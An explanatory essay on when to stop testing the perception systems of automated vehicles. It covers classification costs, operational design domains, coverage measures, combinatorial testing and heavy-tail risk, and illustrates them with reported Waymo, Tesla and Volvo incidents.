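# When to stop adding test cases in the safety verification of machine perception

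## Telling a child from a dog, and what verification must show

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns the raw output of cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving. Safety verification, in the broad sense, means showing before release that errors in this description will cause harm no more often than people are prepared to accept. Much of that work is testing, in which a tester puts the system into one situation after another and compares each response with the right one. An engineer can list nearly all the situations that matter for a lift controller, but nobody can do this for a car on a public street, and the testing still has to end at some point if the car is ever to carry passengers. How to choose that point is unsettled. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao,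 Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists the rule for stopping among the questions still unanswered in current testing of automated vehicles.

### One encounter, from sensor to brake

Suppose an automated car is driving down a residential street at dusk at 40 km/h. A low shape, half hidden by a parked car, moves near the kerb. It could be a small child crawling or a dog.

The software must first detect that something occupies that patch of road. Cameras need light and contrast for this. Lidar measures the return of laser pulses to find distance and three-dimensional shape, even in the dark, and radar does similar work with radio waves. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* separates this step from recognition, because a car has to detect an animal on the road whatever it looks like.

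Classification then attaches a label, usually by giving each possible label a score, such as 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "child" and 0.1 for everything else. Tracking joins the detections from successive moments into one object with a speed and a direction, and must keep following that object while the parked car hides it. Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software uses that estimate to choose a speed and a path, including whether to brake. Developers divide the work in different ways, and one trained network may cover several of these steps.

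The label matters most for predicting what the object will do. In IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015), a Google spokesman said the software used an object's class to predict how it might behave, then chose the car's reaction, also taking speed, direction and erratic movement into account. If the software labels a shape at the kerb "child", the planner may allow for a sudden dash and slow the car early. If the label is "dog", the planner may predict a different path and keep a smaller margin.

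A delay in settling on a label also lengthens the stopping distance. If the car needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it covers 3.3 metres before the brakes act and 8.8 metres while braking, about 12 metres in total. If the software takes another half second to settle on a label, the car travels 5.6 metres further at full speed. A car that would have stopped just short of the shape now hits it at about 32 km/h.

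### What each mistake costs

A child or a dog may be at the kerb, and the software may label it as either one, which gives four possible outcomes. Many systems also allow a third label, "unknown object".

| What is there | Labelled "child" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "unknown object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Correct. The car slows early and leaves room for a dash. | The gravest error. The car plans for a dog's movements and may brake late; the child may die. | Safe if the car slows as it would for a person, grave if it drives on. |
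| Dog | False alarm. The car brakes harder than it needs to, and a driver behind may run into it. | Correct. The car brakes if it safely can; the dog may still die. | A needless slowdown, or a dead dog if the car drives on. |

Treating a child as a dog does far more harm than treating a dog as a child, and this changes how the car should use its scores. Let p be the probability that the shape is a child, M the harm from the first mistake, and F the harm from the second. The car should act as if the shape is a child whenever p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently whenever p exceeds F / (F + M). If M is a thousand times F, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. A car that acted on the most likely label would treat the shape above as a dog, because it scored 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for child, even though 0.3 is far above the threshold. The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated probabilities,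 which the verifiers also need to check.

F is small but not zero. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a report that an empty robotaxi in Denver stopped suddenly in the middle of the street and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven vehicles. Police did not find the robotaxi at fault. Still, a car that always assumed a child and braked hard for every low shape would lead to more such crashes.

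Classifying an object as "unknown" still leaves open how the system should respond to it. The classification is only as safe as the rule the designers set for that response, which has to cover paper bags and drifting leaves as well as children.

### What developers have reported

In the last week of October 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, invited employees to bring their children in Halloween costume to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The children walked around the cars while the sensors collected data. According to IndustryWeek, the software at the time sorted every object into one of four classes: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other object. Google wanted it to use movement and basic shape to recognise a child in a tall pointed hat as a child, not as a go-kart with an aerial. Korosec (2015), in *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act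 Around Kids*, quotes Google as saying that it takes extra care around children because they may dart across a road and parked cars easily hide them. The exercise supplied examples to learn from, but neither account gives a pass mark or a detection rate, so a verifier can conclude little from them about how well the cars would have done on a street.

The four classes are out of date. Waymo's public statements since then point to finer distinctions but don't include a full list of classes. In a later Halloween post, written after 10 million miles on public roads, Waymo described two rules that relied on distinctions the old scheme didn't make: its cars drove more conservatively around children than around adults, and more cautiously when the software detected something unfamiliar, such as a group of people dancing in dinosaur costumes. By 2023 the company could also state that its software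 had identified a dog as a dog, which the 2015 scheme could class only as "other object".

That statement followed a collision on 21 May 2023, when a Waymo car struck and killed a small dog in San Francisco. The car was driving itself at about 23 mph with a safety driver in the seat. The dog had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and the safety driver reported being unable to see it. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) reports the company's initial finding that the system had identified the dog correctly but could not avoid it. Accounts of the braking differ. CarAdvice's *Autonomous car kills dog in San Francisco* says neither the system nor the safety driver applied the brakes, while Mahoning Matters' *Self-driving car couldn’t avoid running over and killing dog in street* (2023) says both failed to brake in time. Both cite TechCrunch. Waymo's filing with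 the federal regulator, reproduced in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023), covers neither detection nor braking.

Waymo also rebuilt the collision in simulation, replacing the car with a model driver who is always attentive and never tires, and concluded that this driver could not have avoided the dog either. Both findings are Waymo's own. If they are right, a perception test that counts correct labels would have scored this encounter as a success, even though it ended in a collision. The official forms also gave little weight to the harm to the dog. The California report entered the animal under property damage, and the federal record reads "No Injuries Reported".

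Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*, an opinion piece about a cat that a Waymo car killed in October 2025, argues that verifiers can learn about children from collisions with pets, because toddlers occupy the same low, cluttered space beside the kerb, where sensors mounted high on a vehicle work worst. The physical argument is reasonable, but the statistical evidence is thin, since it consists of three collisions, as the piece concedes. The piece also counts a collision with a dog in May 2023 among those at low speed around pick-up and drop-off, whereas the federal record has the car proceeding straight at 23 mph. Companies do not always disclose whether the software detected the animal, which would be the most helpful fact. Waymo's statement in KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* omitted it after another of the company's cars hit a small dog some weeks after the cat's death.

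### The terms, applied to the encounter

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and hours, in which a driving system is designed to work. A developer who doubts the system on the residential street at dusk can move the boundary to exclude it. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., and when someone asked Elon Musk in October 2026 why they could not run later, he gave pets as the reason: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026).

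Even within narrow limits the environment stays *open*, meaning that objects and situations can appear that are not on any list made beforehand, such as a child inside a cardboard box.

A *scenario* is how the road scene and everyone in it change over time. Zhao and colleagues distinguish levels of abstraction, two of which matter most for testing. A *logical scenario* gives ranges, such as a shape 30 to 70 centimetres high moving at up to 3 metres per second, with the car at 20 to 50 km/h. A *concrete scenario* fixes the values, for instance at 45 centimetres, 1.2 metres per second and 40 km/h. Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. A *kind of case* is a category into which the verifier sorts encounters, such as "crawling child, partly hidden". The verifier chooses these categories, and a colleague might choose finer ones.

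A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that sets off unsafe behaviour even though no component is broken. At dusk, it might be a child's dark jacket against dark tarmac, which keeps the child from standing out even though the camera works as designed.

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether the output was right. This is easy in simulation, because the tester placed the child in the scene. On a real street, the oracle may be a person studying the same dim footage as the software, and two honest witnesses can disagree about whether the car behaved safely. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car moved off from a stop sign. Maxwell reports that her father ran forward with the pushchair, that the car stopped about 13 feet away, and that he believes she could easily have died. Waymo answered that its sensors had detected the pedestrians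 and that the car had already stopped before the father stepped in.

A *coverage criterion* is a rule for measuring what share of a defined set of items the tests have exercised. Five shape heights, four light levels and three degrees of concealment give 60 combinations, so tests that reach 45 of them cover 75 per cent. A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed in advance, under which testing may end, such as full coverage without a collision or a set number of random scenarios without a failure.

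The remaining terms concern probability. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the cases that the system will meet in use. The ODD fixes which encounters can happen, and the profile adds how often each one does. From it comes the *probability of failure per scenario*, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile. Zhao and colleagues write it as an integral over the space D of all concrete scenarios in the ODD:

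pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx, for x in D

Here Op(x) is the operational profile and I(x) equals 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not. The formula adds up the probabilities of the scenarios in which the system fails.

A rare kind of case can account for much of the risk. Suppose that 999 scenarios in 1,000 are ordinary and that the car fails in one in ten million of those. The remaining scenario in 1,000 has a low, half-hidden shape at dusk, and there the car fails once in 10,000. Each group contributes about one failure per ten million scenarios, so about half of all failures come from the dusk cases. If the testers have never met these cases, they belong to the *missing mass*, the total probability, in use, of all kinds of case not yet seen. The missing mass is then at least 0.001, and an estimate based on the ordinary cases alone gives only about half the true failure rate.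 *Residual risk* is the risk of harm that remains when testing has stopped. It depends on severity as well as frequency, so a failure that kills a child counts for more than one that only jolts a passenger.

### Verification and validation

In the narrow sense, *verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* means checking whether the specification is right for the world. A car's software might be required to detect any person at least 80 centimetres tall within 0.3 seconds of their coming into view. The car may pass every test of this requirement and still be unfit for the street at dusk, because the requirement doesn't cover a crawling child, who is shorter than that.

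A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows in practice that the two questions are separate. The US accident investigator's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a nine-year-old who got out of a queuing car near her school and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, some 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact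 energy.

By those figures, the car detected and braked well. But in the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. Part of the inquiry is verification, such as whether the car kept to posted speed limits. The part about the system's intended behaviour near schools is validation, which Waymo's comparison does not address. The comparison places the human driver in the same situation, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly down that street to begin with.

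Whoever approves a car for street use at dusk has to deal with both matters, which raises three questions. Do the verifiers know all the kinds of case the street can produce? Have they tested each kind enough? What risk remains when they stop testing?

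## Why the list of cases has no end

Verifiers who tried to list every kind of case an open street can produce would never finish, for five separate reasons. These reasons prove different things, and only one of them, that rare kinds may be very numerous, bears directly on how dangerous it would be to stop adding cases.

### No definition of a child in pixels

Verification in its strictest form is mathematical proof. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) write in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise statement of the property the system should have. A checking program then either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample. Engineers can supply all three for a device driver, but Seshia and colleagues ask what the property would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

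It would have to be a rule that takes an image and settles whether it shows a child. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) works through the attempt for pedestrians. A sufficient condition picks out images that almost certainly show one, for instance an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. A necessary condition excludes images that almost certainly do not, since anything 8 feet tall or more is not a pedestrian. Together they enclose the class from either side:

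limbs, torso and head, standing ⇒ pedestrian ⇒ under 8 feet tall

Neither condition settles whether the shape at the kerb is a child or a dog. The sufficient condition does not apply because a crawling child is not standing, and the necessary condition does not exclude a child or a dog because both are under 8 feet tall. Dropping the word "standing" doesn't help much, because the rule then has to distinguish an arm from a foreleg. "Arm", "leg" and "head" are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian". This difficulty is known as the grounding problem.

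Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules capture human categories only in part and examples have to supply the rest. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component fully and then check it against the specification. A training set cannot replace that specification because it is always incomplete. A developer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) also thought it hard to write precise specifications for everything a driving system does, and described working with general measures of safety, performance and comfort instead.

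The number of cases is still finite. The number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than four million digits. A computer could in principle print them all. But nobody can write a program that keeps every image of a child and discards the rest, so verifiers cannot generate all the images of a child or check a collection of them for gaps.

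Testers can still use partial rules. For example, shifting an image one pixel to the right or adding snow to it should not change the output, so testers can make new cases from old ones this way. Seshia and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object while moving. This property is easy to state precisely without referring to children. However, the car still has to perceive the object, and a single minimum distance does not account for the extra room a child needs.

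### Attributes multiply

Verifiers who give up on a definition can describe children by their attributes. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) suggests pose, movement, activity, lighting, concealment, clothing, crowd density and the surrounding situation as attributes for pedestrians. Each attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Twenty attributes with five values each give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. A simulator running a thousand tests a second would need about 3,000 years to run them all, and another five-valued attribute would increase that to about 15,000 years.

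A full validation must cover combinations of many factors besides a pedestrian's appearance. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) draws on experience of autonomous vehicle projects to list such factors along four axes: the operational design domain (ODD), the objects and events that the car must detect and respond to, the car's own manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. Verifiers must generally deal with every combination, either by showing that the car copes with it or by placing it outside the intended use. The lists include bouncing drink cans, funeral processions and insects smashed on a sensor, and Koopman and Fratrik call them "almost certainly incomplete".

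However, a list of combinations does end, and its length depends on how finely the verifiers divide each attribute. With three values per attribute instead of five, the twenty attributes give about 3.5 billion combinations, which the simulator would finish in 40 days. Many combinations are impossible or make no difference to the car.

One test can stand in for similar tests if the car behaves the same way in all of them. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a simulated scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of the car. The delay before the pedestrian sets out, the distance walked and the length of the hesitation could each take any value in a range, so the number of possible scenarios had no limit. A little over 1,000 simulations produced several dozen safety violations. They also showed ranges of values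 where the car was reliably safe, others where it was reliably unsafe, and some where it was marginal. When the researchers repeated selected tests on a track with a robotic dummy, the car behaved broadly as it had in the simulations, and it hit the dummy once.

Trained networks do not always behave so smoothly. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows pictures of a car and a bus that a network stopped recognising after changes so slight that he had to magnify them. His slides also describe a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole. Separate tests of people and poles would not have found that failure.

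People choose the attributes. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that a formal description of the operating conditions depends on human understanding of what varies in them. A network may respond to something that no one thought to include. Koopman, in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, writes that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction sites. Verifiers who had sorted clothing into light and dark could have tested all 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations without trying a yellow raincoat.

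### New kinds arrive

In 2017 Volvo's Large Animal Detection system had trouble with kangaroos. The S90 and XC90 models used it to watch for deer, elk and caribou, according to BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*. ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* explains that the system judged an animal's distance by reference to the ground. On a flat road, the further away an animal stands, the higher its feet appear in the camera's picture. A leap also raises the feet in the picture, so a kangaroo in mid-air looked further away than it was, then closer when it landed.

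A list of cases made in one country can omit a kind of case that is the most common of its sort in another. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reports that Volvo, after researching moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden, had spent 18 months studying kangaroos in Australia to build a system that could detect them. The difficulty was an assumption that holds for a walking moose but fails for an animal that hops. A motorists' association attributes 80 per cent of animal collisions on Australian roads to kangaroos.

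Other kinds are new everywhere. Electric scooters for hire reached many cities only in the late 2010s, so a verifier working in 2015 had no reason to include a test case of a child riding on the front of one. Delivery robots, which Koopman and Fratrik list among the things a car must interact with, are another low shape at the kerb that is neither a child nor a dog.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the kangaroo as evidence that one new object may be enough to challenge a system. It argues that the search for faults "may continue forever" because someone can always find another type of scenario. This is the clearest case of a list without an end, because even a complete list would go out of date. The kangaroo example does not show how often new types of scenario appear or how many of them the car would handle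 badly.

### Rare kinds may be very many

Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns what happens when developers find and fix failures. He calls a distribution heavy-tailed when it has so many different very rare events that together they make up a substantial part of the total.

Call an encounter a surprise if the car meets something its developers did not prepare it for and acts unsafely. Suppose surprises occur once in 10,000 encounters. Ten kinds of case could cause them, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 100,000 kinds could, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The total is 10⁻⁴ either way, and a passenger would notice no difference. The developers would:

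| | Ten kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by fixing ten kinds | All of it | 0.01 per cent |
| Surprises expected in a million encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Different kinds among those surprises | 10, each met about ten times | About 100, nearly all met once |
| Risk removed by fixing every kind met | All of it | About 0.1 per cent |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, fixing ten of them lowers the rate from one surprise in 10,000 encounters to one in 10,001. The testers would need about 700 million encounters to see even half of the kinds.

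Koopman made the same point by assuming one unsafe surprise per million miles and a test programme of a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the testers see each about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the testers see about 1 per cent of them, and after fixing those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises. According to the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a process of driving, failing and fixing might therefore never reach acceptable safety.

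The calculation assumes that each fix works and corrects only the kind of case it targets. If training on a child in a cardboard box also teaches the car about a child in a laundry basket, developers have fewer separate kinds to find. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on rare failures, argues instead that rare problems are qualitatively different and that patching one does not fix the others. Fixes can also fail. Koopman's 2026 essay cites a press report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that training one network to do the whole driving task makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but says the cause is not yet settled.

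There is little evidence on whether real streets resemble the world of ten kinds or the world of 100,000. Koopman titled a 2018 slide on the subject "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". *Driving the long tail*, by the driving-systems developer Mobileye, asserts that rare scenarios collectively dominate the safety risk. It also gives a reason why failures in these scenarios might survive training. Training reduces average error, and a situation with probability p adds only about p to that average even if the car fails every time it occurs, so there is little pressure to remove the failure.

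Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences assembled a collection of driving images. Voxel51's *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving* reports that each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of 344,966 images. These figures show that some classes are rare in such data, but they cannot show how many are missing, because the researchers had to name a class before they could count it.

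### Old results expire

A test result applies to one version of the software and one state of the world. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* warns that gradual changes in a city's appearance can make a trained model less valid. New street lighting or a fashion for dark winter coats could do this even if no new kinds of object appeared.

The software usually changes faster. Salay and colleagues note that training a network twice on the same data may produce different results, and that networks that behave alike may differ greatly internally. Verifiers therefore cannot easily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Problems may also spread to neighbouring components. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* said that a slight error in a learned component could lead to "complete degradation of the entire system".

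A test that still runs after the software changes may no longer test anything useful. Hauer and colleagues imagine a car that moves into a gap between two others on a motorway. One version of the software comes too close to the car in front, so the test exposes a fault. The next version keeps a larger distance and therefore never attempts the manoeuvre. The old test now contains no lane change, so the testers have to generate new tests for this version.

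Repairs made during testing raise the same problem. If developers rerun a fixed set of simulations and correct faults until the car passes, they show only that the car is free of the faults those simulations can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the "pesticide paradox", an old term from software testing, and conclude that developers need fresh test data after a fix.

Verifiers can still finish testing a version of the software if its developers freeze it. The verifiers have to start again, at least in part, when they find a fault serious enough to repair, when the developers issue an update, or when the street has changed enough to matter.

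### An endless list need not be dangerous

A system can be safe enough even if the list of possible cases never ends. Suppose infinitely many kinds of case are missing from the verifiers' list. The most likely has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per encounter, and each one after that is half as likely as the one before. These probabilities add up to 10⁻⁹, so an unlisted kind turns up on average once in a billion encounters. The world of 100,000 rare kinds has a finite list, but its surprises are 100,000 times as frequent.

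The residual risk depends on the missing mass, how often the car fails in the cases that make it up, and how much harm those failures do. A car that slows down for any low shape it cannot classify may cope with most of the kinds of case its verifiers never thought of. For Koopman, the question is whether developers can "catch enough" edge cases for people to accept the residual risk. He believes robotaxis are at least a decade from that point, if they can reach it at all, but this is his judgement and the essay does not calculate the risk. Verifiers can start to calculate it from how often testing still turns up new kinds of case.

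Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because events that are rare for one car can happen often in a large fleet. If a fleet has 10 million encounters a day, a surprise with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per encounter happens about once every 100 days, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁴ happens about 1,000 times a day.

Rare cases can also come in clusters. Developers might argue that they will watch for near misses and respond before a similar case causes a loss. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, accept this as a possible argument but add that it must account for edge cases that occur together. For example, a costume that hides a child's outline may be very rare over a year, but on Halloween every car in a city may meet several before anyone has time to correct the software.

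### Drivers have no list either

People can pass a driving test without having seen every kind of child, and examiners are not expected to list them all. If we accept this for people, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

Koopman agrees that human drivers have edge cases too, but says they extend their experience differently. A driver who has never seen a child inside a cardboard box knows that boxes do not walk, and will probably slow down on seeing one walking. Often the driver only needs to sense that something is wrong and brake to gain time. A trained model may not be able to do this. In Koopman's example, a system trained on dry and wet roads may respond to a damp road as if it were fully dry, and may do so with high confidence.

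His claim that machine learning has no common sense is broad, and the essay includes no experiment comparing drivers with machines on unfamiliar cases. But the reply does not depend on that claim. A driving examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because the learner has spent years learning what children, dogs and boxes do, and because the examiner knows from long experience how people who drive well for an hour tend to drive afterwards. For a trained network, the verifiers have to show separately that good behaviour in tested cases carries over to untested ones.

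## Covering the situations a system may meet

Verifiers can make an endless list of situations finite by deciding beforehand which differences between situations they will count. They can then measure how much of the list their tests cover and stop at a fixed figure, such as 100 per cent. This figure is easy to calculate, but how useful it is depends on how the verifiers drew up the list.

### Turning the ODD into a list

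The list of situations to test starts from the developer's description of the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a California filing, gives roadway type as its first attribute. Roadway type alone is too broad to test against, because one type includes quiet streets, rows of parked cars and whatever may come out from between them.

Verifiers therefore choose further attributes, cut each one into a small number of values, strike out the combinations that cannot occur, and count the rest. For the residential street, they might choose six attributes:

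| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Object | crawling child, walking child, adult, dog, paper bag | 5 |
| Light | daylight, dusk, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Concealment | none, half, nearly all | 3 |
| Speed of the car | five bands of 10 km/h, from 0 to 50 | 5 |
| Movement of the object | still, along the kerb, into the road, away from it | 4 |

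Multiplying the numbers gives 4,800 combinations. At ten minutes each on a test track, they would take 800 hours.

Dividing a range into bands hides differences within each band. Tests at 31 km/h and 39 km/h count as covering the same band, but with the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier example, the car needs about 8 metres to stop from the lower speed and nearly 12 from the higher one.

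All 4,800 combinations are possible, but longer lists of features produce many impossible ones. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) excludes these by arranging features in a tree, where a feature appears only below the features it depends on. For example, a flat list of three yes-or-no features (several lanes, oncoming traffic and a lane change) gives eight combinations, two of which have the car changing lane on a road with only one. In a tree, the lane change sits below "several lanes", which leaves the verifier with six combinations, four for roads with several lanes and two for single-lane roads.

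The tree excludes only the combinations that someone has explicitly ruled out as impossible. Schallau and colleagues treat their count as an upper bound because they did not think it feasible to work out exactly which combinations could occur. Any impossible class left in the tree will always look like a gap in the tests.

### Requirements, scenarios and situations

The list can include items other than combinations of attributes. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed research up to August 2019 and found 26 papers that used some form of coverage to test self-driving vehicles or related autonomous systems. They grouped the papers by the kind of item counted.

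Twelve papers used requirements coverage, the share of the system's stated requirements that the tests have checked. With the 80-centimetre requirement from the earlier example, tests can reach 100 per cent coverage without including a crawling child.

Eight papers used scenario coverage, the share of a predefined set of scenarios that the tests have exercised. Typical scenarios are changing lanes and following another vehicle. A verifier could add one in which a child comes out from behind a parked car.

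The other six used situation coverage, which Alexander, Hawkins and Rae of the University of York proposed in a 2015 report. It measures the share of possible situations that the tests have exercised. A situation can include elements inside the vehicle as well as outside it, so one situation might combine a crawling child, dusk and a dirty camera lens.

These categories are less clear-cut in practice, since 12 of the 26 papers did not name their criterion and Tahir and Alexander had to infer it. They also found that 23 of the papers relied on simulation alone.

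*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) cites two conditions that Alexander, Hawkins and Rae set for a useful measure: it should give a percentage, and 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide by. Neither can the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

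de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, use these conditions to sort published measures. Some give no percentage. One, by Glasmacher and colleagues, gives a percentage that reaches 100 only with an infinite amount of data. Others can reach 100 per cent, but only because someone has listed the states, regions or scenarios before testing starts. The two conditions make a measure suitable for a stopping rule. They do not require the listed items to matter for safety.

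### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing avoids running all 4,800 combinations. It relies on the assumption that a failure usually depends on only a few attributes at once. When the detector missed a person standing next to a light pole, for example, the failure depended only on the person and the pole.

To measure *t-way coverage*, the verifier takes every possible choice of t attributes and every combination of their values. The coverage is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test. With t = 2, the items are pairs, such as "crawling child, dusk" or "fog, 30 to 40 km/h". Object and light alone give 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The total for all six attributes is half the difference between the square of the sum of the numbers of values and the sum of their squares:

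(25² − 107) / 2 = 259 pairs

A single test contains 15 pairs of attribute values, one for each way of choosing two attributes from six. The suite needs at least 25 tests, because each test contains only one of the 25 pairs of an object and a speed band.

In this example 25 tests are also enough. Number the values of each attribute from 0, in the order of the table above, and run one test for every pair of an object number k and a speed number s. Set the other four attributes by these rules, keeping only the remainder after division by 5:

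- light = k + s
- weather = k + 2s
- concealment = k + 3s
- movement = k + 4s

If a rule gives a number that an attribute does not have, the tester may choose any of that attribute's values. For k = 0 and s = 3, the rules give a crawling child moving into the road on an unlit, rainy night, with the car at 30 to 40 km/h. Concealment comes out as 4, which is not one of its numbers, so the tester may choose any level of concealment. The method works because the numbers for any two attributes determine k and s, so each pair of numbers comes up exactly once in the 25 tests. The whole suite takes just over four hours on the test track.

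Schallau and colleagues report that Li and others used this kind of coverage to generate abstract driving scenarios, each standing for a class of concrete ones. The number of tests rises quickly as the verifier asks for more attributes in combination:

| What the tests must contain | Items | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 25 | 5 |
| Every pair | 259 | 25 |
| Every triple | 1,423 | at least 100 |
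| Every full combination | 4,800 | 4,800 |

The 25 tests can contain at most 500 of the 1,423 triples. They may also miss the encounter at the start of this account, a crawling child half hidden at dusk. Under the rules, only one test, for k = 0 and s = 1, must combine a crawling child with dusk, and the tester chooses the concealment. If the tester leaves the child in full view, no test includes that encounter, yet pair coverage is still 100 per cent.

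Some measures require even less than coverage of pairs. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Weissensteiner and others that breaks an ODD down into logical scenarios and measures coverage of each continuous parameter separately. It does not consider combinations of parameter values, so a test suite could score well without including a child at dusk.

Now suppose delivery robots appear on the street, and the verifiers add them as a sixth kind of object. There are now 279 pairs, and the old suite covers 259 of them, so its coverage falls from 100 to 92.8 per cent although the car has not changed. Five more tests, one at each speed, can cover the missing 20 pairs. If the robots had been on the street for a year before anyone added them to the list, coverage would have stayed at 100 per cent for that whole year.

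Coverage can also rise without any new tests. If the verifiers tested every pair except those involving snow, they have covered 238 of the original 259, or 91.9 per cent. If the developer then excludes snow from the ODD, coverage becomes 100 per cent. This change is legitimate as long as the car stays off the road when it snows.

### Ranges without natural steps

Height and speed vary continuously, so their values can't be counted as object kinds can. For such parameters, *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as a ratio of volumes. Each continuous parameter is one dimension of a space, and the volume of the space is the product of the lengths of the parameters' ranges. The verifier multiplies this volume by the number of combinations of the discrete attributes to get the total volume, V.

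A single test is a point and has no volume, so the verifier has to give it one. If a result is to count for values up to w on either side of the tested value, the test covers a width of 2w in that dimension. Multiplying these widths gives the volume of one test, V₀. The number of evenly spaced tests needed to fill the space is

n = V / V₀, rounded up

A verifier might test a car's perception of shapes 30 to 70 centimetres high, moving at up to 3 metres per second, while the car travels at 20 to 50 km/h. If each test covers 5 centimetres, 0.25 metres per second and 2.5 km/h on either side of its own values, the ranges divide into 4, 6 and 6 cells, giving 144 combinations. With four light levels and three degrees of concealment, the verifier needs 1,728 tests. Halving all three tolerances multiplies that by eight, to 13,824.

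The safety argument depends on the tolerances, because the method assumes that a car which passes at 45 centimetres would also pass at 41 and 49. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues write that they "optimistically assume" the community has solved the problem of how much one test represents and accepted the solution. The simulated pedestrian crossings described earlier support the assumption that similar cases give the same result in those scenarios, but the network that stopped recognising a bus after an invisible change is evidence against relying on it for perception.

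This definition of coverage counts volume only if the car has passed a test showing it to be safe, so a collision leaves a hole even though the tester has run that scenario. Some holes cannot be closed. For example, if a child runs out 3 metres in front of a car at 40 km/h, the car reaches the child before its brakes act. Verifiers then have to show that no driving system could have avoided the collision from that starting point, and a count of tests run would not reflect that extra work.

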